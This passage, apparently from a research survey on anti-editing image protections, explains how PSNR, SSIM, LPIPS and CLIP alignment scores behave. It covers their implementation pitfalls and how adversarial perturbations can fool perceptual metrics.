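Wang and colleagues showed the same effect on a photograph of a boat. They distorted it in five ways, each with an MSE of 210, or a PSNR of 24.9 decibels. SSIM was 0.990 after a shift in brightness, 0.917 after a stretch in contrast, 0.775 with scattered black and white pixels, 0.705 after blurring and 0.695 after heavy JPEG compression. In another test, they started from a noisy image with an SSIM of 0.302. They followed the gradient of SSIM while holding the MSE at 2,500, and raised the score to 0.934 or lowered it to −0.541. A protector could use the same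 procedure to raise a perturbed image's SSIM without reducing its MSE.

In one case from Kim and colleagues' experiments, PSNR and SSIM disagree about which perturbation is less visible. Their method blurs the perturbation by different amounts in different regions of the photograph. With the blur fixed at zero, PSNR between x and x' was 32.9 decibels and SSIM was 0.55. With the full method, they were 31.1 decibels and 0.93. The unblurred perturbation was therefore less visible by PSNR but much more visible by SSIM. SSIM's formula explains at least part of this disagreement, because blurring turns fine grain into gradual changes of brightness, which SSIM hardly penalises.

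### Is SSIM more than a rescaled squared error?

Horé and Ziou, in *Image quality metrics* (2010), derived a simple mathematical relationship between PSNR and SSIM that holds for blur, random noise and two kinds of compression. In *Understanding SSIM* (2020), a critique of the index, Nilsson and Akenine-Möller cite this result and note that the relationship is nearly linear for images of similar brightness when SSIM is between 0.2 and 0.8. They question whether SSIM can be based on perception when it follows squared error so closely, since squared error is not based on perception.

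The two-bracket formula shows that the critics are right about the algebra, but it also contains the local variance, which differs between regions and between photographs. PSNR and SSIM should agree when the same kind of noise grows stronger on one picture, but they can disagree when the noise moves from sky to foliage or changes from fine to coarse, as in Kim and colleagues' results. Perturbation methods differ in where they add noise and how coarse it is, so reporting both scores is worthwhile.

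Researchers still disagree about whether SSIM's division by brightness and contrast matches human vision. Venkataramanan, Wu and colleagues, including Alan Bovik, who helped to design SSIM, argue in *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Structural Similarity* (2021) that it does. By Weber's law, the smallest change in brightness that a person notices is roughly proportional to the existing brightness. They show that SSIM's luminance term likewise depends almost entirely on the relative change in brightness, provided C₁ is small compared with the squared brightness. They make the same argument for contrast masking.

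Nilsson and Akenine-Möller reply that both effects concern something seen against its background within one picture, whereas SSIM compares two separate pictures. They also give examples where the score and the eye part ways:

- A black image and one of grey level 2 are hard to tell apart, but the formula gives 0.62. For white and level 253, the same distance apart, it gives more than 0.9999.
- They added a fine checkerboard pattern of plus and minus 6 levels to a photograph and compared it with the same photograph carrying the opposite pattern. They saw little or no difference, but SSIM was negative at many pixels.
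- Close to a strong edge SSIM stays high even where noise is plainly visible, because the edge raises the variance of every window that includes it.

The first example may arise because ordinary image files already space their values so that equal steps look roughly equal. Dividing by brightness again would then exaggerate changes in dark areas. The second example is especially relevant to adversarial images because many perturbations are faint, fine-grained patterns that change pixel values by a few levels. SSIM may overstate how visible they are at a normal viewing distance.

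The main evidence for SSIM comes from human ratings. In the 2004 paper, volunteers rated 344 compressed images, and SSIM predicted their ratings better than PSNR on every measure Wang and colleagues used. Its accuracy depends on the kind of distortion, though. The designers' website, *The SSIM Index for Image Quality Assessment*, reports a rank correlation between SSIM and human ratings of 0.95 for one collection of distorted images and 0.77 for another. Venkataramanan and colleagues tested about a dozen SSIM implementations on a collection with 24 kinds of distortion and found correlations between 0.61 and 0.76. Those distortions included noise, blur, compression and colour changes, but no adversarial perturbations. The ratings therefore give good support for using SSIM on compressed photographs but only indirect support for using it on protected ones.

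### Settings that change the score

Venkataramanan and colleagues call SSIM a "bendable ruler" because programs compute it differently. The table shows how much a few implementation choices can change the SSIM score for the flat patch and the noise of variance 85.3 used above. The choices in the last two rows are mistakes.

| How the program treats the noisy patch | PSNR | SSIM |
|---|---|---|
| One channel at full size | 28.8 dB | 0.41 |
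| Independent noise in red, green and blue, converted to greyscale | 32.3 dB | 0.61 |
| One channel, shrunk to half the width and height | 34.8 dB | 0.73 |
| Values from 0 to 1, with settings for 0 to 255 | 77.0 dB | 1.00 |
| Values from −1 to 1, with settings for 0 to 1 | 22.8 dB | 0.15 |

SSIM's designers recommend shrinking large images first to account for viewing distance. For a 512 by 512 image, the usual size for Stable Diffusion v1.5, this means averaging each 2 by 2 block of pixels to get a 256 by 256 image. If the noise in the four pixels is independent, this averaging cuts its variance to a quarter. Zhang's *Evaluation of SSIM* lists skipping this step as one reason researchers report different results for the same images. Lomont (2023), in *Problems using SSIM for image quality comparisons*, compared scores from several programs with the designers' published scores for 982 images.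 The programs skipped the shrinking, and their scores were off by almost 0.08 on average and by more than 0.3 at worst.

For protected photographs, whether to shrink the images before scoring them is partly a policy choice. Shrinking approximates what a person sees at a normal distance, while scoring at full size is stricter and closer to what someone sees when zooming in. Kim and colleagues found that existing protections concentrate their noise in fine detail, so shrinking is likely to improve their scores.

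The 2004 paper defines SSIM for greyscale images only. Many programs convert colour pictures to grey first, which averages away part of any noise that differs between channels and hides changes of hue. Nilsson and Akenine-Möller made pairs of visibly different colours that score about 0.99, and Lomont shows recoloured photographs that score 1.000 against the original. A perturbation designed to change colour but not brightness could therefore get a perfect score. Other programs score each channel separately and average the results, with weights that vary between programs. PSNR has the same ambiguity, since video researchers often compute it on brightness alone.

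According to *AudioLift*, the SSIM function in the Python library scikit-image uses a 7-by-7-pixel window with equal weights by default. The video tool FFmpeg uses an 8-by-8-pixel window and moves it four pixels at a time. Small windows give noisier estimates, while large ones mix smooth areas with textured ones. Venkataramanan and colleagues were surprised to find that equal weights predicted human ratings better than the original design's bell-curve weights, particularly in small windows.

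PSNR and the constants in SSIM both depend on L, the range of possible pixel values. Software for diffusion models often stores images with values from −1 to 1, a range of 2. If the program assumes a range of 1, PSNR comes out 6 decibels too low and SSIM's constants are too small. SSIM's formula also assumes nonnegative values, so the experimenter should convert such images back to the 0 to 255 scale first. The scale also affects the perturbation budget. A limit of 16/255 applied on the −1 to 1 scale allows a change of only 8 levels on the 0 to 255 scale, instead of the intended 16.

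A paper should name the program it used to compute PSNR and SSIM, and state the SSIM window, colour handling, data range and image size. Within one table, the same code should score every method, including those with published scores. Researchers can test an unfamiliar program on a flat grey square with added noise drawn uniformly from ±16/255. For a single-channel image at full size, the program should return a PSNR of about 28.8 decibels and an SSIM a little above 0.4.

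### Why both scores mislead on edited pictures

Wang and colleagues define SSIM for two images that "have been aligned with each other". A photograph and its perturbed version are aligned, but the edits made from them may not be, even with a paired seed, because the perturbation can slightly shift where the editor places an object.

Suppose both edits give a man the same tweed jacket, but the weave sits a few pixels further left in the perturbed edit. If the shift is larger than the details of the weave, the two patches are uncorrelated. With a variance of 2,000 in each patch, the MSE is 4,000, PSNR is 12.1 decibels and SSIM is 0.01. Those scores would fit a ruined picture, yet a viewer would see the same jacket. A new pose has a similar effect over a larger area, since it changes which pixels belong to the person and which to the background.

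A recoloured background lowers PSNR and SSIM by very different amounts. Suppose a plain wall fills 60 percent of the picture and has grey level 90 in one edit and 150 in the other, with everything else identical. PSNR falls to 14.8 decibels, but SSIM falls only to 0.93 because the wall is flat in both edits. If the new colour had the same grey level as the old one, a greyscale SSIM would not fall at all. If one edit had a bookcase in place of the plain wall, SSIM in that region would drop almost to zero. The adversary may still have a convincing fake in all these cases.

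PSNR and SSIM make the opposite error when an important change covers only a small part of the picture. Suppose two edits, each 512 pixels square, differ only in a face measuring 60 by 60 pixels. The face belongs to the person in the photograph in the clean edit, and to a stranger in the perturbed edit. Because the face covers only 1.4 percent of the picture, an MSE of 1,500 inside it gives an MSE of just 20.6 for the whole picture, or a PSNR of 35.0 decibels. If SSIM averages 0.3 over the face, it is still about 0.99 overall. These scores would be typical of a barely visible perturbation, even though the protection has achieved what a person afraid of being recognised would want. PSNR for the face alone is 16.4 decibels, which reveals the change. The experimenter should choose such a region before seeing the results, since a search through many regions would probably find one that makes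 the method look good.

PSNR can also rank failed edits in the wrong order. If the clean edit has a variance of 4,000 and one protection turns the output into a blank grey of the same average brightness, the MSE is 4,000 and PSNR is 12.1 decibels. If a second protection instead yields an unrelated but realistic picture with the same average brightness and contrast as the clean edit, the MSE is 8,000 and PSNR is 9.1 decibels. A lower PSNR counts as better for the protector, so the second protection scores 3 decibels better, even though the adversary might be able to use the realistic picture. SSIM is close to zero for both outputs, so it hardly separates them.

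Some variants of SSIM relax the requirement for alignment. Nilsson and Akenine-Möller describe one, complex wavelet SSIM, that tolerates small shifts and rotations. It could reduce the penalty for the displaced tweed, but it wasn't designed for changes as large as a new pose or a different background.

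## What does LPIPS capture and miss?

LPIPS compares the features that a neural network computes from two images, instead of their pixel values. The network has learned to classify photographs, so its features respond to edges, textures and parts of objects. LPIPS therefore predicts better than PSNR or SSIM which of two distorted images people will find closer to an original. But LPIPS can be misleading for adversarial images in particular, because a perturbation can change a neural network's features, and therefore the LPIPS score, without visibly changing the image.

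### From two images to one number

Zhang, Isola and colleagues (2018) introduced LPIPS in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric*. They built versions on three existing classification networks: AlexNet, VGG and the much smaller SqueezeNet. The calculation has five steps:

1. Pass both images through the same network and record the output of several layers (five for AlexNet and VGG). Each output is a grid of positions, with a list of numbers at each position. Each number belongs to a channel, which is the response of one learned filter.
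2. Scale the list at every position to length 1.
3. Subtract one image's list from the other's, and multiply each channel's difference by a fixed weight.
4. Square the results and add them up over the channels.
5. Average over all positions in a layer, then add up the layers.

For images a and b, this gives

LPIPS(a, b) = Σ_l 1/(H_l W_l) · Σ_{i,j} ‖ w_l ⊙ (â_{l,ij} − b̂_{l,ij}) ‖²

where l is the layer, H_l and W_l are the height and width of its grid, and i and j give the position. The hats mark scaled lists, w_l holds the channel weights, and ⊙ multiplies channel by channel.

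Suppose a layer has only two channels, and at one position the first image gives (3, 4) and the second gives (4, 3). Scaling turns these into (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.6), which differ by (−0.2, 0.2). With weights of 1 and 0.5, the weighted difference is (−0.2, 0.1), and the position contributes 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.05. If the first image had given (6, 8), the result would be the same, because scaling removes the strength of the response and keeps only the balance between channels. Identical images score 0, but the formula does not cap the score at 1.

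### Fitting the weights to human judgments

Zhang and colleagues studied what people consider similar by showing Amazon Mechanical Turk workers a small image patch and two distorted versions of it, and asking which version was closer to the original. They collected about 484,000 judgments, each taking around three seconds. The distortions included noise, blur, compression, colour changes, shifts, warps and the typical flaws of image-processing networks. Other patches came from real algorithms that sharpen, enlarge or colour images, or generate intermediate video frames.

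Training left the classification network unchanged and fitted only the channel weights, 1,152 for AlexNet and 1,472 for VGG. A small extra network received the LPIPS distances of the two distorted patches and predicted which patch people would choose. The procedure adjusted the weights to improve this prediction and kept them from going below zero, because a larger difference in a feature shouldn't reduce the distance between two images. About half of AlexNet's weights ended at exactly zero, including 80 percent of those in the first layer.

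The table gives the percentage of human judgments each method agreed with. Guessing would score 50. People score only 73.9 overall because they often disagree with each other. "Pixel distance" is the root of the summed squared error, and it ranks images in the same order as PSNR.

| Method | Artificial distortions | Real algorithms | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel distance | 68.9 | 60.3 | 63.2 |
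| SSIM | 69.7 | 59.8 | 63.1 |
| Untrained network | 70.6 | 61.1 | 64.3 |
| AlexNet, equal weights | 76.8 | 65.0 | 68.9 |
| LPIPS with AlexNet | 78.7 | 65.3 | 69.8 |
| LPIPS with VGG | 79.4 | 64.1 | 69.2 |
| People | 82.6 | 69.5 | 73.9 |

The column for real algorithms is the fairest test, because LPIPS was fitted on the same kinds of artificial distortion as those in the first column. LPIPS with AlexNet still beats SSIM on the real algorithms by 5.5 points. Most of this advantage comes from the classification network, since the fitted weights add less than a point to AlexNet's overall score. When the researchers retrained all of AlexNet on the judgments, agreement rose on the artificial distortions but fell on the real algorithms.

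These results support LPIPS as a measure of visible damage to small patches. The judgments didn't cover adversarial perturbations or images edited from a written prompt. Zhang and colleagues chose patches of 64 by 64 pixels partly to keep people's attention on low-level similarity rather than on what the picture shows. Using LPIPS to compare two complete edited images therefore goes well beyond this evidence.

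### Versions, scaling and resolution

An LPIPS of 0.3 from AlexNet doesn't mean the same as 0.3 from VGG. The two versions add up different features with different weights, and training didn't put their distances on a common scale. If one version's distances were all twice as large, the small network that predicted people's choices could have learned to compensate. Kang and colleagues' threshold of 0.225 for lost protection, for example, applies only to the LPIPS version and image size they used.

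According to PyPI's *Perceptual Similarity Metric and Dataset*, the page for the official LPIPS software, researchers should state which version they used. The page recommends AlexNet, the default, for measurement and describes VGG as closer to the traditional choice for optimisation. The release number also matters because release 0.0 contained a normalisation bug and 0.1 is now the default, according to IQA-PyTorch's *lpips arch*, the documentation for another implementation.

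The official LPIPS software expects colour images with values from −1 to 1. If an experimenter supplies values from 0 to 1, black becomes mid-grey and the contrast halves, so the network compares two washed-out pictures, but the program still returns a plausible number. Values from 0 to 255 are far outside the range of the photographs on which the network learned its features. Printing the smallest and largest values just before the calculation can reveal either mistake.

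LPIPS depends on image resolution because the network's filters cover a fixed number of pixels. AlexNet's first filters are 11 pixels wide, about a sixth of the width of a patch from the human study and about a fiftieth of the width of a 512-pixel picture. Shrinking a picture before scoring it puts more of the scene under each filter, so LPIPS values from different image sizes aren't comparable.

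### What LPIPS adds when comparing edits

LPIPS responds to some kinds of damage that pixel errors understate, most clearly blur, which can spoil a picture while changing most pixel values only slightly. In Zhang and colleagues' comparisons, a deep network often gave a large distance to blurred patches that SSIM rated as close. If a perturbation makes the editor produce smeared skin or a repeating pattern, LPIPS is likely to register it.

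LPIPS also tolerates small shifts better than PSNR and SSIM do. The tweed jacket whose weave sits a few pixels to the left gets an SSIM near zero, but many of a network's deeper features respond to a weave anywhere within a larger area. Moving one image by a single pixel could still noticeably change the original LPIPS score, so Abhijay Ghildyal and Feng Liu designed a shift-tolerant version.

LPIPS measures how much the features of two images differ, but it doesn't take the prompt as input, so it doesn't measure whether the differences matter to the person in the photograph. Suppose the prompt asks for a man in a police uniform, and the clean edit shows one. One perturbed edit shows him in a different police uniform on a different street, and another leaves him in his own clothes but keeps the street. The first may well have the higher LPIPS because more of the picture has changed, but only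 in the second has the attack prevented the fake.

Averaging over positions adds to this problem. The stranger's face in the earlier example fills 1.4 percent of the picture, so even an average LPIPS of 0.7 over the face would add only about 0.01 to the score for the whole picture. Deeper features near the face would raise this a little, because they draw on a wider area. Scoring the face alone helps with this too.

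Newer metrics handle image content better than LPIPS does. The NIGHTS dataset contains human judgments of larger images and focuses on properties such as pose, object shape and the number of items. In *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics*, Croce, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025) found that R-LPIPS, a variant of LPIPS, agreed with 71.6 percent of these judgments. DreamSim, which combines three larger networks and was trained on NIGHTS judgments, reached 96.2 percent. CLIP embedding similarity reached 82 to 87 percent without any such training.

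### Fooling LPIPS in both directions

Kettunen, Härkönen and Lehtinen (2019), in *E-LPIPS*, showed that an attacker can make LPIPS too high or too low. In one experiment, they changed photographs as much as possible towards a completely different picture while keeping each one's LPIPS from the original no higher than that of a slightly noisy copy. The resulting pictures looked very different from the originals. With the VGG version of LPIPS, their pixel distance from the original averaged 16.2 times that of the noisy copy, which corresponds to a PSNR about 24 decibels lower.

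The other experiment raised LPIPS as far as possible while limiting the pixel distance. The changes were hard to see, but under the VGG version of LPIPS, the average distance between the original and altered images was 3.12 times the distance between two different photographs in the collection.

Kettunen and colleagues traced this to LPIPS being much more sensitive to small changes in some directions than in others. For a very small change v, LPIPS is approximately ½vᵀHv, where H is a matrix of second derivatives whose eigenvalues measure this sensitivity. Across ten photographs, the largest eigenvalue was on average 4,540 times the mean. Random noise spreads over all directions, so its effect on LPIPS depends on the mean eigenvalue. An adversarial change of the same size could therefore raise LPIPS thousands of times as much, provided it is small enough for the approximation to hold. In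 the least sensitive direction, which they measured on smaller images, the eigenvalue was a few millionths of the mean.

Ghazanfari, Garg and colleagues (2023), in *R-LPIPS*, confirmed the problem under the kind of pixel limit that protection methods use. With a limit of 0.05, or about 13/255 if pixel values run from 0 to 1, they pushed nearly every image in a large test set above an LPIPS of 0.5, which they took from earlier work as the point where people can see a difference.

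Ghildyal and Liu (2023) showed in *Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics* that PSNR and SSIM are also vulnerable to attack. They took patches from Zhang and colleagues' collection on which all five judges had agreed, and perturbed the preferred patch until the metric ranked the other one higher. The table shows how often this succeeded when the metric's original ranking matched the judges' preference. The PGD attack could change each pixel value by up to about 4 levels out of 255, and the other attack changed a single pixel.

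| Metric | Judgments reversed by PGD | Judgments reversed by one pixel |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel distance | 24% | 43% |
| SSIM | 54% | 18% |
| LPIPS with AlexNet | 78% | 82% |
| LPIPS with VGG | 88% | 66% |

One pixel matters more in these 64-by-64 patches than in a full photograph. The PGD result is more worrying for protection research because the attack used half the common budget of 8/255.

Most protective perturbations target an editor rather than LPIPS, but a perturbation made for one network can affect another. Ghildyal and Liu also tested this by attacking the AlexNet version of LPIPS, first moving pixels slightly and then adding 20 steps of PGD. These images reversed 43 percent of the VGG version's correct judgments, compared with 26 percent for SSIM and 12 percent for pixel distance. A perturbation aimed at an editor's encoder might likewise raise the LPIPS between a photograph and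 its protected version by more than the visible change warrants, but none of these experiments measured that effect directly.

The risk is greatest when a method includes LPIPS in its objective. If a protector adds a penalty to keep LPIPS low between x and x', the optimisation may find visible changes that barely raise LPIPS. A method that instead maximises LPIPS between the two edits may find differences that nobody would notice, although the perturbation can only produce them through the editor. In both cases, the reported LPIPS measures how well the optimisation worked and is weak evidence of what people see. Evaluating with AlexNet instead of VGG helps only partly, because attacks transfer between the two networks.

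### Hardened versions

Kettunen and colleagues' remedy, E-LPIPS, applies the same random transformation to both images before comparing them, and averages the distance over many transformations. It shifts, flips and shrinks the images, swaps their colour channels and changes their brightness. The researchers also included more of the network's layers, randomly switched off a few features and replaced an operation that keeps only the strongest response in each small area. In the first experiment above, these changes together reduced the distance the attacker reached from about 16 times the noisy copy's distance to 3.0 times, even though the attack took the random transformations into account. In the second, the distance fell from 3.12 to 0.63 times the distance between different photographs. Agreement with human judgments stayed about the same, at 69.2 percent. But a precise score takes at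 least 300 evaluations per pair of images.

E-LPIPS did less well in later tests. When Ghildyal and Liu applied the attack that only moves pixels, it reversed 21 percent of E-LPIPS's correct judgments but only 6 percent of those made by ordinary LPIPS with VGG, the network E-LPIPS is built on.

Ghazanfari and colleagues used adversarial training to make R-LPIPS, refitting the channel weights on patches while an attack perturbed them. In their own tests on one group of distortions, an attack with a budget of 8/255 cut the agreement of ordinary LPIPS from 83.5 to 68.4 percent and that of R-LPIPS from 83.0 to 74.8 percent.

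In *LipSim*, Ghazanfari, Araujo and colleagues (2023) trained a network to imitate DreamSim, using only layers that cannot enlarge the difference between two inputs. Adding a perturbation δ to an image is guaranteed to change its LipSim distance to any other image by at most the perturbation's length ‖δ‖₂, the square root of its summed squared values. A perturbation of length 2 reduced DreamSim's agreement with people from 96.2 to 0.9 percent, but LipSim's only from 85.6 to 72.2 percent.

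The guarantee is of little use for typical protected photographs. A 512-by-512 colour picture has 786,432 values, so a perturbation that changes every value by 8/255 has a length of 27.8. The guarantee then limits the change in LipSim's distance to 27.8, which is uninformative because that distance can never exceed 2. Even at a length of 0.42, the guaranteed agreement with human judgments was only 11 to 25 percent, depending on the version.

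Croce and colleagues tested several metrics with a stronger attack, which perturbed the reference image for 100 steps with a budget of 4/255. They also adversarially trained CLIP's image encoder and used the similarity of its embeddings as a metric. The table shows percent agreement with human judgments. BAPPS is Zhang and colleagues' collection of patches.

| Metric | NIGHTS | NIGHTS, attacked | BAPPS | BAPPS, attacked |
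|---|---|---|---|---|
| DreamSim | 96.2 | 0.5 | 73.1 | 0.0 |
| R-LPIPS | 71.6 | 16.2 | 72.8 | 7.0 |
| LipSim | 85.1 | 32.8 | 73.1 | 7.0 |
| Hardened CLIP | 95.0 | 87.2 | 74.7 | 29.2 |

A score below 50 is worse than guessing, because the attack reverses judgments that were correct. R-LPIPS did far worse here than in its designers' test, even though the attack budget was half as large, so the earlier attack was probably too weak to reveal the problem. Hardened CLIP held up well on NIGHTS but not on BAPPS, where the differences are in fine detail. It could provide a second check on whether two edits show similar content. None of the metrics in the table is reliable for judging faint noise on a photograph when an attacker targets that metric.

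### When the metric picks the winner

The choice between LPIPS and a pixel-based score can change which protection ranks first, even if nobody has attacked either metric. *DIA* (Hong, Son and colleagues, ICCV 2025) provides an example. It protects photographs by attacking editors that use DDIM inversion, which runs the denoising process backwards to find noise from which the model can rebuild the photograph. The editor then denoises that noise with a new prompt. One variant of the attack, DIA-PT, pushes the latent as far as possible from its starting point during inversion. The other, DIA-R, makes the rebuilt picture differ as much as possible from the input.

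They tested both on 700 images and nine combinations of inversion and editing methods. The scores below measure how well each edit preserved the background, the part of the photograph the prompt should not change. AdvDM and PID are earlier protections. Bold marks the best result for the protector in each column.

| Input | PSNR ↓ | Mean squared error ↑ | SSIM ↓ | LPIPS ↑ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unprotected | 24.38 | 0.0071 | 0.812 | 0.091 |
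| PhotoGuard | 19.65 | 0.0148 | 0.658 | 0.262 |
| AdvDM | 19.63 | 0.0167 | 0.593 | 0.284 |
| PID | 20.03 | 0.0151 | 0.621 | 0.288 |
| DIA-PT | 18.22 | 0.0237 | **0.565** | **0.341** |
| DIA-R | **16.31** | **0.0460** | 0.590 | 0.294 |

DIA-R produces almost twice the squared error of DIA-PT, but DIA-PT causes the larger change in SSIM and LPIPS. Hong and colleagues explain that DIA-PT spreads a uniform artificial pattern across the picture, which strongly affects both metrics. DIA-R's larger pixel errors may include broad changes in brightness or contrast. Brightness shifts barely affect SSIM, and the scaling step in LPIPS can remove part of a change in contrast.

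The choice of metric also affects how large an improvement appears. Measured by squared error, DIA-R does nearly three times as much damage as AdvDM, the best earlier method in the table. Its LPIPS score is only slightly higher than PID's (0.294 versus 0.288), and a paper that reported LPIPS alone might have described the two as equal.

PhotoGuard does better than PID on PSNR but worse on mean squared error, although both scores come from the same pixel errors. PID probably has more extreme cases, which affect an average of decibels less than an average of squared errors.

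DIA-PT is better for an owner who wants visible artefacts to expose a fake, and DIA-R is better for one who wants the background's colours and brightness to differ greatly from the original's. Neither ranking measures whether the requested change appeared in the edited region. Experimenters should decide which of these outcomes they want, and name the score that measures it, before running the comparison.

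## What do CLIP alignment scores capture and miss?

Unlike PSNR, SSIM and LPIPS, CLIP can compare an edited image with its prompt, because it embeds images and text in the same space. It can also compare two images by subject rather than by pixels or texture. Its scores usually distinguish a dog from a footballer, but they are unreliable for finer differences, such as a missing crown or the wrong man's face. The scores also cover a narrow range, and papers rescale them in ways that make published values hard to compare.

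### How CLIP relates images to words

OpenAI released CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training) in 2021. It consists of an image encoder f_I and a text encoder f_T, which output embeddings of the same length. OpenAI trained them on about 400 million image-text pairs from the web.

The measure of agreement is the cosine similarity of two embeddings u and v:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

It is 1 when the embeddings point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. Training took 32,768 pairs at a time and computed the cosine of every image with every text in the batch. It then treated each image as a multiple-choice question, in which text j has the probability

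p_j = exp(100 · cos_j) / Σ_k exp(100 · cos_k)

and adjusted both encoders to make the true text more probable. It did the same for each text, with the images as the choices. The factor of 100 is a scale that the training itself adjusted, up to that maximum.

This formula helps explain why the scores have such a narrow range. Suppose all the wrong texts have the same cosine with an image. If the true text's cosine is 0.10 higher, its probability is 40 percent, and at 0.15 higher it is 99 percent. Widening the gap further barely reduces the training loss, and the formula doesn't require a good match to have a cosine near 1. According to *FoCLIP* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025), even well-matched images and texts reach a cosine of only about 0.3. Image and text embeddings occupy separate regions of the shared space, which researchers call the modality gap.

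Two images usually have a much higher CLIP cosine than an image and a caption, even when the images are only loosely related. CLIP's training compared images with captions, not with other images, so it didn't directly push different images apart. *Personalized Residuals for Concept-Driven Text-to-Image Generation* (2024) used CLIP to compare generated images with photographs of a particular object. Stable Diffusion scored 0.62 without training on that object and 0.71 after fine-tuning on the photographs. With DINO, a network trained on images without captions, the scores were 0.29 and 0.47.

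### Three scores

Researchers use CLIP embeddings in three ways:

- The image alignment score is cos(f_I(a), f_I(b)) for two images a and b.
- The text alignment score is cos(f_I(y'), f_T(c)) for an edit and its prompt.
- Directional similarity is cos(f_I(y) − f_I(x), f_T(c₁) − f_T(c₀)), where c₀ describes the photograph before the edit and c₁ describes the intended result.

The terms "image alignment" and "text alignment" come from Custom Diffusion, a method Kumari and colleagues described in *Multi-Concept Customization of Text-to-Image Diffusion* (2022). Custom Diffusion fine-tunes an image generator on a few photographs of a subject, such as someone's dog, so that the generator can depict the same dog in new scenes. Image alignment compares the generated pictures with the photographs, and text alignment compares them with the prompts. Kumari and colleagues wanted both scores to be high,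 but protection researchers who later borrowed the image alignment score usually wanted it to be low.

Directional similarity measures how closely the change in the image matches the change in the text. Subtracting the "before" embedding from the "after" embedding cancels much of what the two versions share, such as the person and the setting. It also cancels any constant offset between image and text embeddings, which reduces the effect of the modality gap.

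Directional similarity needs two captions, but many prompts are instructions such as "make him wear a suit", so the experimenter has to write the captions separately. The score is also unstable when the editor returns a near-copy of the photograph, because f_I(y') − f_I(x) is then a very short vector whose direction depends on trivial differences. For an exact copy, the score is undefined. Directional similarity alone is therefore a poor measure for protections like that of Abdel Magid and colleagues, which aim to make the editor copy its input. Reporting the length of f_I(y') − f_I(x) as well would reveal such cases.

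### One name for several quantities

Papers convert the cosine to other scales, often without stating which. Some report (cosine + 1)/2, which changes the range from −1 to 1 into 0 to 1. Others use CLIPScore, a measure of how well an image fits a caption, which multiplies the cosine by 2.5 and replaces negative values with zero. Others multiply the cosine by 100.

| Cosine | (cosine + 1)/2 | 2.5 × cosine | 100 × cosine |
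|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.90 | 2.00 | 80 |
| 0.60 | 0.80 | 1.50 | 60 |
| 0.30 | 0.65 | 0.75 | 30 |
| 0.15 | 0.575 | 0.375 | 15 |

The scale also affects how large an attack's effect appears. If the cosine falls from 0.80 to 0.60, the loss is 25 percent, but on the (cosine + 1)/2 scale the same change is from 0.90 to 0.80, a loss of 11 percent. Multiplying the cosine by a constant does not change the percentage loss.

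One table can report CLIP scores on two different scales. Custom Diffusion's scores for single objects were 0.795 for text alignment and 0.775 for image alignment. A raw cosine of 0.795 between a picture and a prompt would be far above the usual maximum, but dividing by 2.5, CLIPScore's scaling factor, gives a plausible 0.318. *Mix-of-Show* (2023), which follows the same evaluation, confirms that its text alignment was computed with the CLIPScore software. The image alignment of 0.775 looks like a raw cosine. The higher text score therefore doesn't show that the pictures matched the words better than they matched the photographs.

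The same method gets different image alignment scores in different papers. Custom Diffusion scored 0.775 in its own paper, 0.71 in *Personalized Residuals* and 0.82 in *AlignIT* (2024), which adjusted the score to focus on the object of interest. The papers may also have used different objects and prompts.

The names of these scores also vary. Pan and colleagues use "CLIP Score" for the cosine similarity between two images, although "CLIPScore" usually means a comparison between an image and a text. *Equilibrated Diffusion* (2026) uses the clearer labels CLIP-I for image pairs and CLIP-T for image-text pairs.

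Papers on protection also differ in which two images they compare. Xue and Chen (2024), in *Pixel is a Barrier*, cite Custom Diffusion for their "IA-score" and define it as the similarity between the edited image and the original photograph. They compute it for clean and perturbed edits, so the effect of the attack is the difference between the two scores. Kim and colleagues define a score of the same name as the similarity between "the source image and the protected image". Taken literally, this score would measure how visible the perturbation is. But they list it among their measures of effectiveness, where lower is better, and explain that those measures compare images generated from protected and unprotected photographs. They therefore probably compare y' and y, despite the wording of their definition.

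The meaning of a score depends on which pair of images is compared. If an attack does nothing, comparing y' with y gives exactly 1, provided the seeds match. Comparing y' with x gives the clean edit's score, which was 0.94 in one of Xue and Chen's tests, so 0.94 there means no attack at all. Kim and colleagues also report 0.94 for PhotoGuard after an adversary has tried to remove the perturbation, but in their case it probably means that an attack had some effect.

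Kim and colleagues' results also illustrate the narrow range. Across three kinds of editing and all the protections they compared, average image alignment ranged only from 0.86 to 0.96, while LPIPS for the same edits ranged from 0.21 to 0.45. Measuring a floor makes such numbers easier to interpret, for example by scoring edits against prompts that belong to other photographs. If clean edits have a text alignment of 0.257, mismatched prompts score 0.150 and perturbed edits score 0.235, the attack has removed about a fifth of the available agreement, even though the raw score fell by only 0.022. A paper should also name the version of CLIP, because each version has its own embedding space and typical scores.

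### What CLIP adds

Text alignment can resolve some cases where LPIPS is misleading, such as the two police-uniform edits described earlier. The alignment score should be higher for the edit with a different uniform and street than for the one that left the man in his own clothes, because the prompt asks for a police uniform but doesn't specify its exact design.

Image alignment scores also change little when an image's layout or colour changes. Pan and colleagues compared ten methods that fool classifiers by altering an image's colours, textures, shapes or content. The three methods below show how far CLIP can disagree with the other scores. All the scores compare the altered image with the original.

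| Method | PSNR | LPIPS | CLIP image similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| ColorFool | 9.77 | 0.510 | 0.845 |
| ACA | 11.00 | 0.597 | 0.744 |
| SCA | 20.58 | 0.136 | 0.890 |

ColorFool, which recolours parts of the picture, had the lowest PSNR of all ten methods but the fourth-highest CLIP similarity. ACA, which regenerates the picture with a diffusion model, had the lowest CLIP similarity. In one of Pan and colleagues' examples, the original shows a woman in a sled with a man beside her, and the woman is missing from ACA's version. CLIP similarity ranks these two methods more sensibly than PSNR does for judging whether two pictures show the same things.

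This tolerance is a weakness when the edit is meant to change colour. If a prompt asks only for a differently coloured tie, the image alignment score may barely change whether the edit works or fails.

### What CLIP misses

CLIP is trained to match each image to its own caption among thousands of others in a batch, most of which describe unrelated pictures. For a photograph captioned "three dogs to the left of a red car", recognising dogs and a car is nearly always enough, because few other captions in the batch mention both. Training therefore puts little pressure on the encoders to represent the number of dogs, their position or which object is red. An edited image with two dogs on the wrong side of the car can score almost as well as a correct one.

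CLIP alignment scores have a similar problem with identity. Captions often name celebrities but seldom identify private individuals, so a prompt about "a man in a wedding suit" fits a stranger as well as the man in the photograph. Image alignment can't reliably distinguish the two men either, since similar captions would describe them if they were of similar age and wore similar suits.

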